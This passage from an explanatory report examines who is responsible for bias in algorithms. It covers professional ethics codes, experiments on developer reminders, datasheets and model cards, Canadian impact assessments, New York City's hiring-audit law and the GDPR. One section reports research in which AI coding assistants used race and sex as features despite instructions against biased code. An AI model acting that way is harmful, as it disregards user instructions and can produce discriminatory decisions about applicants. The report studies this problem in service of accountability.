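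Individuals should be responsible for what they have the power to do, such as checking the label, reporting doubts and refusing to hide a known flaw. Organisations should give them time to check, protect them when they report something unwelcome, and answer to the people harmed. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, note that the person who has to explain a harm need not be directly responsible for it. Before launching the program, the city could name an official who must answer refused applicants and can order corrections. This would not settle how much blame Ana deserves, but the applicants would no longer have to work that out themselves.

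### What the professional codes require

Professional societies have tried to define each person's share of responsibility more precisely in their codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) last revised its code in 2018. The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) apply to anyone who develops or deploys a model or algorithm, whatever their job title.

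| | ACM code | American Statistical Association guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Data of unknown origin | Understand where personal data came from; do not use them for a new purpose without consent | Before starting, understand the data's origins, revisions, restrictions and fitness for use |
| Foreseeable harm | Take special care over the risks of machine learning; reassess systems with unpredictable risks often, or do not deploy them | Do not knowingly create or perpetuate unfair outcomes; consider effects on groups; plan for failure and retirement |
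| Disclosure of limits | Disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems | Disclose data sources, known biases, assumptions, possible errors and limits on reuse |
| Refusing and reporting | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act | Resist pressure to distort results; take complaints of misconduct discreetly to the proper body |

Both documents reject the defence that someone else collected the data. The statisticians' guidelines are more explicit, naming "existing records" and repurposed data. Ana breached them when she trained the program without checking whether the label was fit for use. Ben complied if he told the city what he couldn't verify. The guidelines also call for prompt correction of substantial errors found after a system is in use, so he would have to act when the 30-day rule was discovered.

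The codes differ over consent. A strict reading of the ACM code would require the city to ask past borrowers before using their files to train a program, unless improving the fund's decisions counts as part of the original purpose. The American Statistical Association requires developers to respect consent where it applies and otherwise to consider the data subjects' interests and welfare. The Association's rule is easier to follow when borrowers have moved away, but it leaves more to the developer's judgement.

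The ACM's language on harm is stronger. *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reports that the code calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. The code also urges companies and their staff to keep some products off the market if they can't reduce the ill effects, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018).

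The ACM code allows for whistleblowing about dangerous systems, while the statisticians' guidelines require discretion about accusations of misconduct against people, so the two need not conflict. Ana's successor could warn the city that the label is wrong without accusing Ana of anything. If the managers ignored the warning and continued to refuse applicants, the ACM code would give the successor some support for going further. The statisticians' guidelines include an appendix for organisations that is meant to protect staff who follow the guidelines, but an employer can disregard it.

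Computing and statistics generally don't require a licence, so a data scientist expelled from the ACM can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses a licence. Many data scientists never join a professional society. One of Weaver's interviewees asked why data scientists couldn't have ethical guidelines as doctors and lawyers do, although the computing and statistics codes already applied to the work.

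A licence could give developers some of the power they lack, because an employee who refused to use an unchecked label could point out that any licensed replacement would have to refuse too. But a licensing body would need to decide what counts as an adequate check, and experts still disagree about which measures of fairness matter. It would also have to decide whether volunteers who post datasets or models online need a licence, since many contributors are such volunteers.

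## Do ethics codes, reminders and training change what developers build?

The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and people who write guidelines or teach ethics courses similarly hope that developers who think about ethics will build different software. Researchers have tested this in a few experiments, either by asking developers what they would do or by examining algorithms that developers built from data they were given.

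### Reading a code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals. Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted online. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each dilemma, all participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

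The ethics code made no statistically significant difference to any answer, among either students or professionals. One dilemma involved writing software to evade a test, as Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the ethics code, 21 said they would write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the code had moved 10 in every 100 professionals to the other answer on an evenly split dilemma, a sample of this size would have detected the change less than one time in five. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment only tested whether the code did more than a general appeal to ethics. In other fields, several experiments have found that codes reduce unethical choices, while others have found no effect. Still, a company that only hands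 out the ACM code has little reason to expect different decisions.

A memorable example may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with.

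### Telling programmers that bias is their job

Many of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed thought somebody else should deal with the harms of AI. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, tested whether a short text could change that attitude. They recruited 263 programmers in the United States for a five-minute online survey. Half read that leading experts consider a programmer's job mainly technical and think specialists, companies and governments should deal with bias. The other half read that experts think programmers share the responsibility. Everyone then rated statements about correcting bias from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

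The programmers who read that they shared responsibility averaged 5.36, compared with 4.72 for the others. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were relatively opposed to equality between social groups. Among them, the averages were 5.02 and 3.71. Programmers more in favour of equality averaged 5.70 and 5.61, so the text hardly affected them.

Every participant read one of the two texts, so the study can't show whether the first lowered people's intentions or the second raised them. If the first text caused most of the difference, companies should worry about managers who tell developers that bias is not their concern. The programmers could also have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for, and they could say they would correct bias in some future project without having to do it.

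### An experiment with 400 programmers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined the algorithms that about 400 programmers built, rather than the programmers' intentions. The task was to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application, using data from an existing OECD survey of adult skills. Most of the programmers were taking a machine learning course at Columbia University and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers, who averaged almost four years of work experience, compared with just over one year for the students.

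The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups:

| Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|
| Biased sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting unrepresentative samples |

According to the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment, the biased sample consisted of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, which put women at a disadvantage. Under the same plan, students within each group were randomly assigned one of two accuracy thresholds for passing and one of two levels of extra credit, and freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

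All the programmers then had to predict the scores of the same 20,000 people, who were representative of the population and did not appear in the training data. Cowgill and colleagues compared the predictions with these people's actual scores. They also asked for predictions about pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm gave the two candidates different scores, it was using gender directly. This second test would not detect the use of a proxy for gender, such as occupation, but the comparison with actual scores could show whether an algorithm underestimated women's scores.

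Most of the bias came from biased data. Programmers who received the representative sample made less biased predictions, and a third of the benefit came from their greater effort, as they worked more hours and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. An institution that pays for better records may therefore also get more careful work from its developers.

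The finding that the data accounted for most of the bias depends partly on the study's design. The researchers chose how far to distort the sample, and with a milder distortion the data would have accounted for less of the bias. The conference summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

### Why a reminder can improve accuracy but leave the bias

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance instead of their bias. Bias here means error that consistently goes in one direction, while variance measures how widely predictions scatter around their average. A prediction's average squared error is the sum of the two:

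average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman's true score is 270, and different programmers' algorithms predict 260 for her on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the programmers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 10, the error falls to 10² + 10² = 200. The predictions are much more accurate, but on average they still underestimate her by 10 points. An employer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the reminder had removed the bias.

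The technical guide, which explained methods such as giving more weight to the kinds of people a sample leaves out, had mixed results. Programmers who understood it reduced bias, but most did not follow the advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of programmers who had received only the reminder. They may have spent time on a method they then applied badly. The programmers who understood the guide may also have been more skilled from the start, so the guide may not fully explain their results.

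This is weak evidence against ethics training in general, because reading a short guide during a homework assignment is very different from taking a course. It does suggest that companies should check whether developers can use a method after being taught it, which attendance records would not show.

### Does it matter who writes the code?

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit-bias scores wrote less biased code. They examined this because some people blame biased algorithms on the programmers' own prejudices, or on the fact that most programmers are men. They recorded the programmers' sex and ethnicity and gave them an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect ideas, in this case gender and careers. About 29% of the programmers were women, but only about 5%, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino,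 so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference for that group.

Programmers of the same sex tended to make similar errors, especially men. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men. If two programmers' errors each have a variance of 400 and their correlation is *r*, the variance of their average is 200 × (1 + *r*). With a correlation of 0.8 this is 360, and with a correlation of 0.4 it is 280. But averaging does not remove a shared bias. If both programmers' algorithms underestimate women by 10 points because they were trained on the same sample, the average will too.

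The VentureBeat headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* is misleading, because the article reports that individual programmers were about equally biased. The experiment doesn't show that a team's make-up is unimportant. Everyone had the same task and the same label to predict, so nobody could object to the project or suggest predicting something else, and people's backgrounds might matter more for those decisions.

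### Warnings that appear while developers work

More specific reminders have produced better results. Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, asked 51 data scientists to build a program to approve or refuse loans, using a supplied dataset. Some saw automatic notifications throughout the work, some only at the end, and some not at all. The notifications pointed out columns such as race and possible proxies for them, missing data, and differences in performance between groups.

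Participants who saw notifications throughout were far less likely than those who saw none to use protected traits as features. They were also more likely to fill in missing values rather than delete incomplete records, and as a group they produced models with smaller differences in performance between racial groups. Participants without notifications could have worked out the same information themselves but did not. This suggests that many developers will act on the result of a check if it appears on the screen, even if they would skip the check when they had to remember to do it.

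*Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* reports a similar result from 34 people who had ten minutes to build a model from mortgage data. One group saw a notice when they selected a trait such as race and, after training the model, saw charts of its bias. They used fewer sensitive features than the other participants, and their models had smaller gaps between demographic groups in how often they correctly identified people who qualified.

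Some evidence suggests that stories help as well. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a short story about unfair lending with Aequitas, a software tool that measures bias. Twelve data scientists worked with the German Credit and Adult datasets. Both the story and the tool led to more responsible practices than no help, without reducing accuracy. The tool improved fairness measures more but took more mental effort, while the story motivated people more. With so few participants, one unusually careful person could have affected the comparison considerably.

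These tools are good at finding problems that software can measure, such as a gap between groups. Ana, the developer in the previous section's example, would not have learned from any of Harrison and colleagues' notifications that the two offices defined a default differently. The label in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment was a standardised test result, so the programmers had no reason to question it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether reminders help developers notice a bad label, the main problem in the hospital algorithm.

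### When an AI assistant writes the code

Developers increasingly let AI coding assistants make choices such as which features a program uses. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write prediction programs for seven tasks, including credit scoring and predicting reoffending. The features they could choose from included sensitive traits, such as race and sex, and irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour. The models used the sensitive traits about 88% of the time. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, included 89% of the sensitive traits but only 11% of the irrelevant ones, so it was not just using every feature on the list.

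A general instruction to avoid biased code had little effect. Explicitly forbidding sensitive traits and telling the model to reason step by step worked best, but some of the code still used them. Most of the models were older open ones, and today's strongest assistants may do better. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that using a sensitive trait doesn't prove that the predictions are unfair.

*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found that telling an AI assistant the user's age and gender could also change the websites it produced. But none of the experiments cited here studied human developers using an AI assistant. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to label biased code, which could help researchers test whether developers notice it. For now, a developer who accepts generated code should at least read the list of features,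 because the assistant may have included race without anyone having decided to use it.

### From the experiments to a workplace

The participants had less to lose than most employees, because they had no manager waiting for a launch and did not risk their jobs by reporting that the data were unsuitable. The tasks were short, and most of the studies gave people a single warning or text. Developers who see the same notification every day for a year might learn to ignore it.

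Cowgill and colleagues' experiment made ethical behaviour unusually easy in one respect. The programmers earned grades or prizes for accuracy on a representative population, so it was in their interest to correct the biased sample. Many employers instead judge a model on test records from the same flawed files, so a developer who corrects the bias may appear to have made the model worse. However, the programmers could not ask for better data, whereas a developer at a company or city can at least try to.

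How others describe algorithmic bias also influences the people who commission algorithms. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) report an experiment on business decision-makers. Arguments that portrayed algorithmic bias as inescapable led managers to abandon AI for manual review, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. That comparison matters because the people who replace an algorithm may be biased too. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers after measuring bias in their decisions, although it also had good reasons to doubt its program.

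### Who should have the duty to reduce bias?

If data cause most of the bias, the people who supply and pay for data can often do more about it than the developer who trains the program. They can fund a representative sample, explain how clerks recorded the outcomes and give developers time to check. They also decide what to reward. It would be unfair to give developers distorted data, a deadline and a code of ethics, and then blame them for the result.

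But these experiments do not excuse developers who do nothing about bias. Some of Cowgill and colleagues' programmers reduced bias using the same poor sample as the others, and Harrison and colleagues' participants improved their models without new data. A developer who can make such a correction should make it, and one who can't should tell managers what data would be needed. A code of ethics might still help if a manager objects, but McNamara and colleagues' dilemmas did not test this.

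Telling the developer of the city loan fund's program to "consider bias" would probably achieve little. The managers could instead require the developer to compare how the two offices define a default, and pay for the days this takes, before any training begins. They could also test the finished program on a small group of applicants who received loans at random, instead of on the old files. The developer would then have a reason to correct the errors in the files, since a program that reproduced them would do badly on the test.

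## Do documentation, impact assessments and audits make developers accountable?

The managers of the city's loan fund can reward careful work only if they can recognise it, and they can't tell from a score whether the program's developer checked the label. Researchers and governments have proposed several kinds of document and test that would show this. But a developer is accountable only if someone who reads the documents can judge the developer's explanation and impose consequences.

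| Instrument | What it contains | Who produces it, and when | Who reads it | What happens if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's origins, contents and suitable uses | The dataset's makers, while making it | Developers looking for data | Usually nothing, though a developer may choose other data |
| Model card | A model's intended uses and its test results for different groups | The model's developers, on release | People choosing a model | Usually nothing, though a customer may go elsewhere |
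| Impact assessment | Answers about a program's risks, often with a score | The institution that will use the program, before launch | Officials and sometimes the public | In Canada, the Treasury Board can act against the department |
| Internal audit | Test results and a report on risks | A separate team in the same company, before launch | Managers | Managers can delay or cancel the launch |
| Independent audit | Test results against stated criteria | An outside auditor, usually once the program exists | The client, and sometimes regulators and the public | It depends on the law; New York City sets no pass mark |

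### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that datasets come with datasheets, like those that list the test results and recommended uses of electronic parts. The makers of a dataset would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who will use, distribute and maintain it. They should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans.

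The researchers tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in a separate section, so the researchers spread them through the rest of the form. After lawyers reviewed it, the researchers also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual questions. Companies probably find this version easier to complete, but readers have to work out whether the facts amount to a violation.

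In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe trained models in a similar way and report test results separately for different groups. For the city's program, an overall false positive rate of 11% would hide the difference between 20% in Northgate and 5% in Riverside. A model card would show both rates, but it would not show that the two offices had defined a default differently.

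Gebru and colleagues do not present datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. A reader who distrusts a datasheet can usually do little except choose other data, which is hard when everyone in a field tests on the same benchmark. Datasheets and model cards therefore create little accountability unless an organisation requires them. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) encourages organisations that gather many datasets to make documentation a condition of submission. Developers would then face a small consequence for not providing a datasheet, because their dataset would be rejected.

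### Filling in a datasheet for someone else's data

Developers can write a datasheet for a dataset they did not make. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provides one for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that Google and OpenAI had used to train influential language models. The dataset's makers had described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics.

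Bandy and Vincent did not need the makers' help to examine the collection. They compared the files and found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were unique and that 98 files were empty. Romance novels made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the website the books came from. A sentence forbidding redistribution appeared 111 times.

Questions about how the makers had worked were harder to answer. Bandy and Vincent answered "unknown" when asked who had collected the books, when, and whether anyone had kept the original files. They wrote "likely no" for ethical review because the makers' article did not mention any. They also estimated that about 3,490 authors had contributed, but their calculation used 7,815 books instead of 7,185. With the correct number, their method gives about 3,200. Readers can catch the error because the datasheet shows the arithmetic.

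The city's developer could answer five of Gebru and colleagues' questions like this:

| Question | What the developer can do | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dataset contain errors or duplicates? | Compare the rows | 38 loans appeared twice. We deleted the copies. |
| Is it a sample of a larger set? | Compare the number of applications with the number of outcomes | Yes. We know who repaid only among approved applicants. |
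| How did anyone obtain and check the label? | Ask both offices and look for a written rule | A manager says both offices waited 90 days to record a default. We could not check, because the city deleted the payment dates. |
| Did people consent to this use? | Read the old application forms | The current form mentions only the loan decision. We could not find earlier forms, so for those years the answer is unknown. |
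| Has anyone analysed the effects on the people in the data? | Search the city's records and ask its privacy officer | Unknown. We found no analysis and have not done one. |

The developer can answer the questions about duplicates and sampling without help. The answer about the label describes the situation of Ben, the hypothetical developer whom a manager misinformed. If Ben had written only "default means 90 days overdue", later readers would have believed it. The managers can see from his fuller answer what still needs checking, and a clerk from the Northgate office could correct it. The answers about consent and effects also identify work for the city, such as announcing the project to past borrowers.

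A blank answer in a datasheet could mean that nobody looked, that someone looked and found nothing, or that the question did not apply. A developer who writes "unknown" and notes where they looked shows that they searched and found nothing. Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet after the fact for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of news photographs with the names of more than 5,000 people. They answered "unknown" to the questions about ethical review, notice to the people shown and any analysis of the effects on them. A developer who wants to use these photographs therefore cannot assume that somebody else has considered those matters.

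Some of the datasheet's more confident answers are less helpful. The answer to the question about sensitive data, such as data revealing people's race, is that everything came from news stories. That gives the source of the pictures but doesn't answer the question, and elsewhere the same datasheet reports the racial make-up of the people in them.

A developer in a hurry could write "unknown" beside every question, so a manager should accept it only with an account of how the developer tried to find the answer.

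### How many datasets have a card?

Hugging Face, the site where developers share datasets and models, offers a template for a dataset card, a short document that describes a dataset. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. Only 7,433 of them, or 30.9%, had a card with anything in it, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with cards but no downloads.

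This does not show that good cards attract users, because popular datasets also tend to have better-funded makers and more volunteers to describe them. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if their software found anything under its heading, so the 86.0% measures whether people wrote something, not whether it was true or useful.

In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. Developers need to know what each column contains, but they can often see that from the data. They are much less likely to discover on their own that the dataset's makers had doubts about the labels.

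An earlier count, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023), had similar results. In July 2022, 28.5% of the site's 6,758 datasets had a card with content. Eight months later there were more than three times as many datasets, and the share with cards had risen by about two percentage points. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also found cards for about 40% of models. Of the 378 model cards they sampled, only one had a section on ethical considerations.

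The people who fill in the cards may not know the answers. McMillan-Major and colleagues, who designed the template, note that the person who uploads a dataset is often not the person who made it. They put the words "More Information Needed" in each section to encourage others to add what they know. They also warn that some authors may describe a harm to justify their work, without trying to prevent it.

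Missing documentation can harm a project, even though critics can fairly call many of these cards paperwork. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite research on AI projects in India, Africa and the United States, in which poor documentation helped cause damaging data problems in 20% of 53 cases. Some teams wasted months of effort or had to abandon their data.

### Canada's impact assessments

A datasheet describes data that people might use for many purposes, while an algorithmic impact assessment covers how one program will affect people. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete one before they use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. The department answers a long questionnaire about the decision, the algorithm and the data, including who collected the data and whether the department has a process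 for testing them for bias.

The answers produce a risk score, which places the program in one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. A department that takes enough precautions may reduce the program's score by 15%. For example, a program with a score of 55% would start at the third level. The reduction would lower its score to about 47% and move it to the second level, where the software may decide alone.

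The department must publish the result, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee behind the directive, can impose consequences if the department does not comply. A datasheet does not create this kind of accountability. However, the department marks its own answers, and officials who want full automation have a reason to be generous. A "yes" to the question about testing for bias could mean months of work or a single afternoon, so someone outside the project has to compare the answers with the files. Even honest assessments cannot reveal everything. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check extensively before piloting it, and it still failed in the pilot.

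### Audits inside a company

An internal audit gives that job to colleagues who did not build the program. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, divided the work into five stages. For the loan program, the auditors would first set out the fund's aims and how the program could hurt applicants. They would find out who had worked on it and how, then collect the developer's documents, including any datasheet. After testing the program, they would weigh the risks and report to the managers.

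Internal auditors can open the files, question the developer and stop a mistake before it affects anyone. Ana, the developer, had the payment dates but never compared them. In an internal audit, a colleague might have asked her how each office defined a default. She would have been accountable by the definition used here, because she would have had to explain herself to people who could delay the launch.

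But she would have been accountable only to her employer. The auditors depend on the same managers for their pay, and refused applicants would probably never see the report. An internal audit works well when the managers want to know about problems, but outsiders need some power of their own when the managers don't.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has tried to provide that power with Local Law 144, which the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the United States. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists an employer's three main duties: have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on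 its website, and tell candidates in the city about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break others.

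For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students in late 2023 to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not apply to them. It covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider cannot see how much weight a company gives the score, and so cannot tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. Wright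 and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Employers with bad results also have a reason to hide them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the person suing. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told other researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

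### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, found in 44 reports by November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 95/150, or 63%, and the ratio would be about 1.27. In general, if a tool selects *s* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* other applicants might belong to it,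 the group's true rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%, which is still too high for a published ratio of 0.9 to be reassuring.

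For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often set a much higher threshold. If a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 from each are above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning the groups do equally well on this measure. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 15 come from one group and five from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

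An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if little or none of the data comes from that employer. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

### Has the city enforced the law?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but candidates can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study.

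The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, and it handled complaints inadequately. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

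The city promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though DCI sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department has a new commissioner, more staff and more money, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. That warning covers the department's work in general, so it is unclear whether the hiring law will become a priority.

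Even so, the law has probably had some effect. Wright and colleagues think it can make employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited is uncertain, since human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require them to be audited.

### Who pays the auditor, and who sets the test?

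Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors. Under the law, an auditor must have no financial stake in the company, but one who often reports unfavorable results may lose clients. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor who stated whether each tool had "passed", and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Clients may have chosen not to publish the audits their tools failed, which would also mislead the public.

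An experiment on factory pollution in India, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2013 and Wright and colleagues cite, suggests a remedy. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A city could similarly collect fees from employers and assign the auditors itself.

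Auditors and their clients also have much freedom to choose the test. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules mostly let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some of this freedom is useful because a test that suits a résumé scanner may not suit a video interview. But an auditor could try several sets of data and report the most flattering result. Gerchick and colleagues would require auditors to test the thresholds employers actually use, show how much missing data could change the results, and consider traits such as age and disability.

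Wright and colleagues suggest that the law could also set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, so that a bad audit would have a consequence. However, ratios for small groups vary a great deal by chance. Suppose a tool selects half of a large group, and each of the 20 people in a smaller group also has a 50% chance of being selected. The smaller group's ratio will fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time, even though the tool favours nobody. A ratio below the minimum would therefore justify investigating the tool, but not banning it automatically.

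### Reaching the developer

Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, whose developers chose the labels and features. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, partly because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. A developer who trained a tool on biased records therefore has no duty under this law to explain that choice. The employer must publish the audit but may know little about how the tool works.

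The auditor may not know much more, because auditors have had difficulty getting the data they needed. Published audit reports rarely describe the access they had. The CommonPool auditors didn't need permission because that dataset was public, but few hiring tools are public, and vendors can reasonably object to handing over trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues mention a compromise in which auditors run any tests they like through the vendor's own system without seeing the model's internal settings. That would show how the tool behaves, but an auditor would still need the training records, or at least a datasheet, to find out whether the label was sound.

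Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer says it gives the score. They also discuss a safe harbour that would protect employers from some lawsuits over results they publish. This would make honest reporting less risky for employers, but it could take away a rejected applicant's best evidence. A narrower version could protect employers only while they correct a problem they have disclosed.

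Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in a public archive. If the law covered all scoring tools, an inspector could then recognise an unregistered tool as a violation without knowing how the company makes its decisions. Employers would also have a reason to refuse software that came without evidence for the audit, and vendors would have to ask their developers for that evidence.

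## What does the law require of developers who reuse data?

New York City's hiring law places no duties on the developer of a biased tool, but broader privacy and discrimination laws sometimes do. Their requirements depend on where the data subjects live and what the algorithm helps to decide. Having used only existing data is almost no defence under European data protection law, but a fairly good one under American privacy law. Whether it is a defence under American discrimination law may depend on a case that a federal court in California is still hearing.

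### Public data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable living person. It regulates "processing", which includes collecting, copying, storing and analysing data, so a developer who downloads a file of names is processing personal data. It makes no general exception for public information. An organisation that scrapes public profiles still needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the data subjects' interests do not outweigh.

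Most of the duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. If the city with the emergency loan fund were in Europe, the city, not the developer it employs, would be the controller. A lone programmer who scraped dating profiles and published them would probably be a controller.

Purpose limitation bears most directly on reuse. An organisation that has collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one, unless the data subjects consent or a law allows it. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which people gave the information, how sensitive it is, how the new use could affect those people, and what safeguards exist. This test is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity and would probably lead to the same conclusions about the city's loan files.

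Under the related principle of data minimisation, a controller may use only the data it needs. This is hard to apply in machine learning, because developers often can't tell which columns will improve a prediction until they try them. But they can test the columns on a small sample first and drop any that don't help.

A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the data subjects must normally notify them within a month. It must explain who holds the data, why, and where it came from, including whether the source was public. The controller is exempt if notifying them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, for example by publishing the information.

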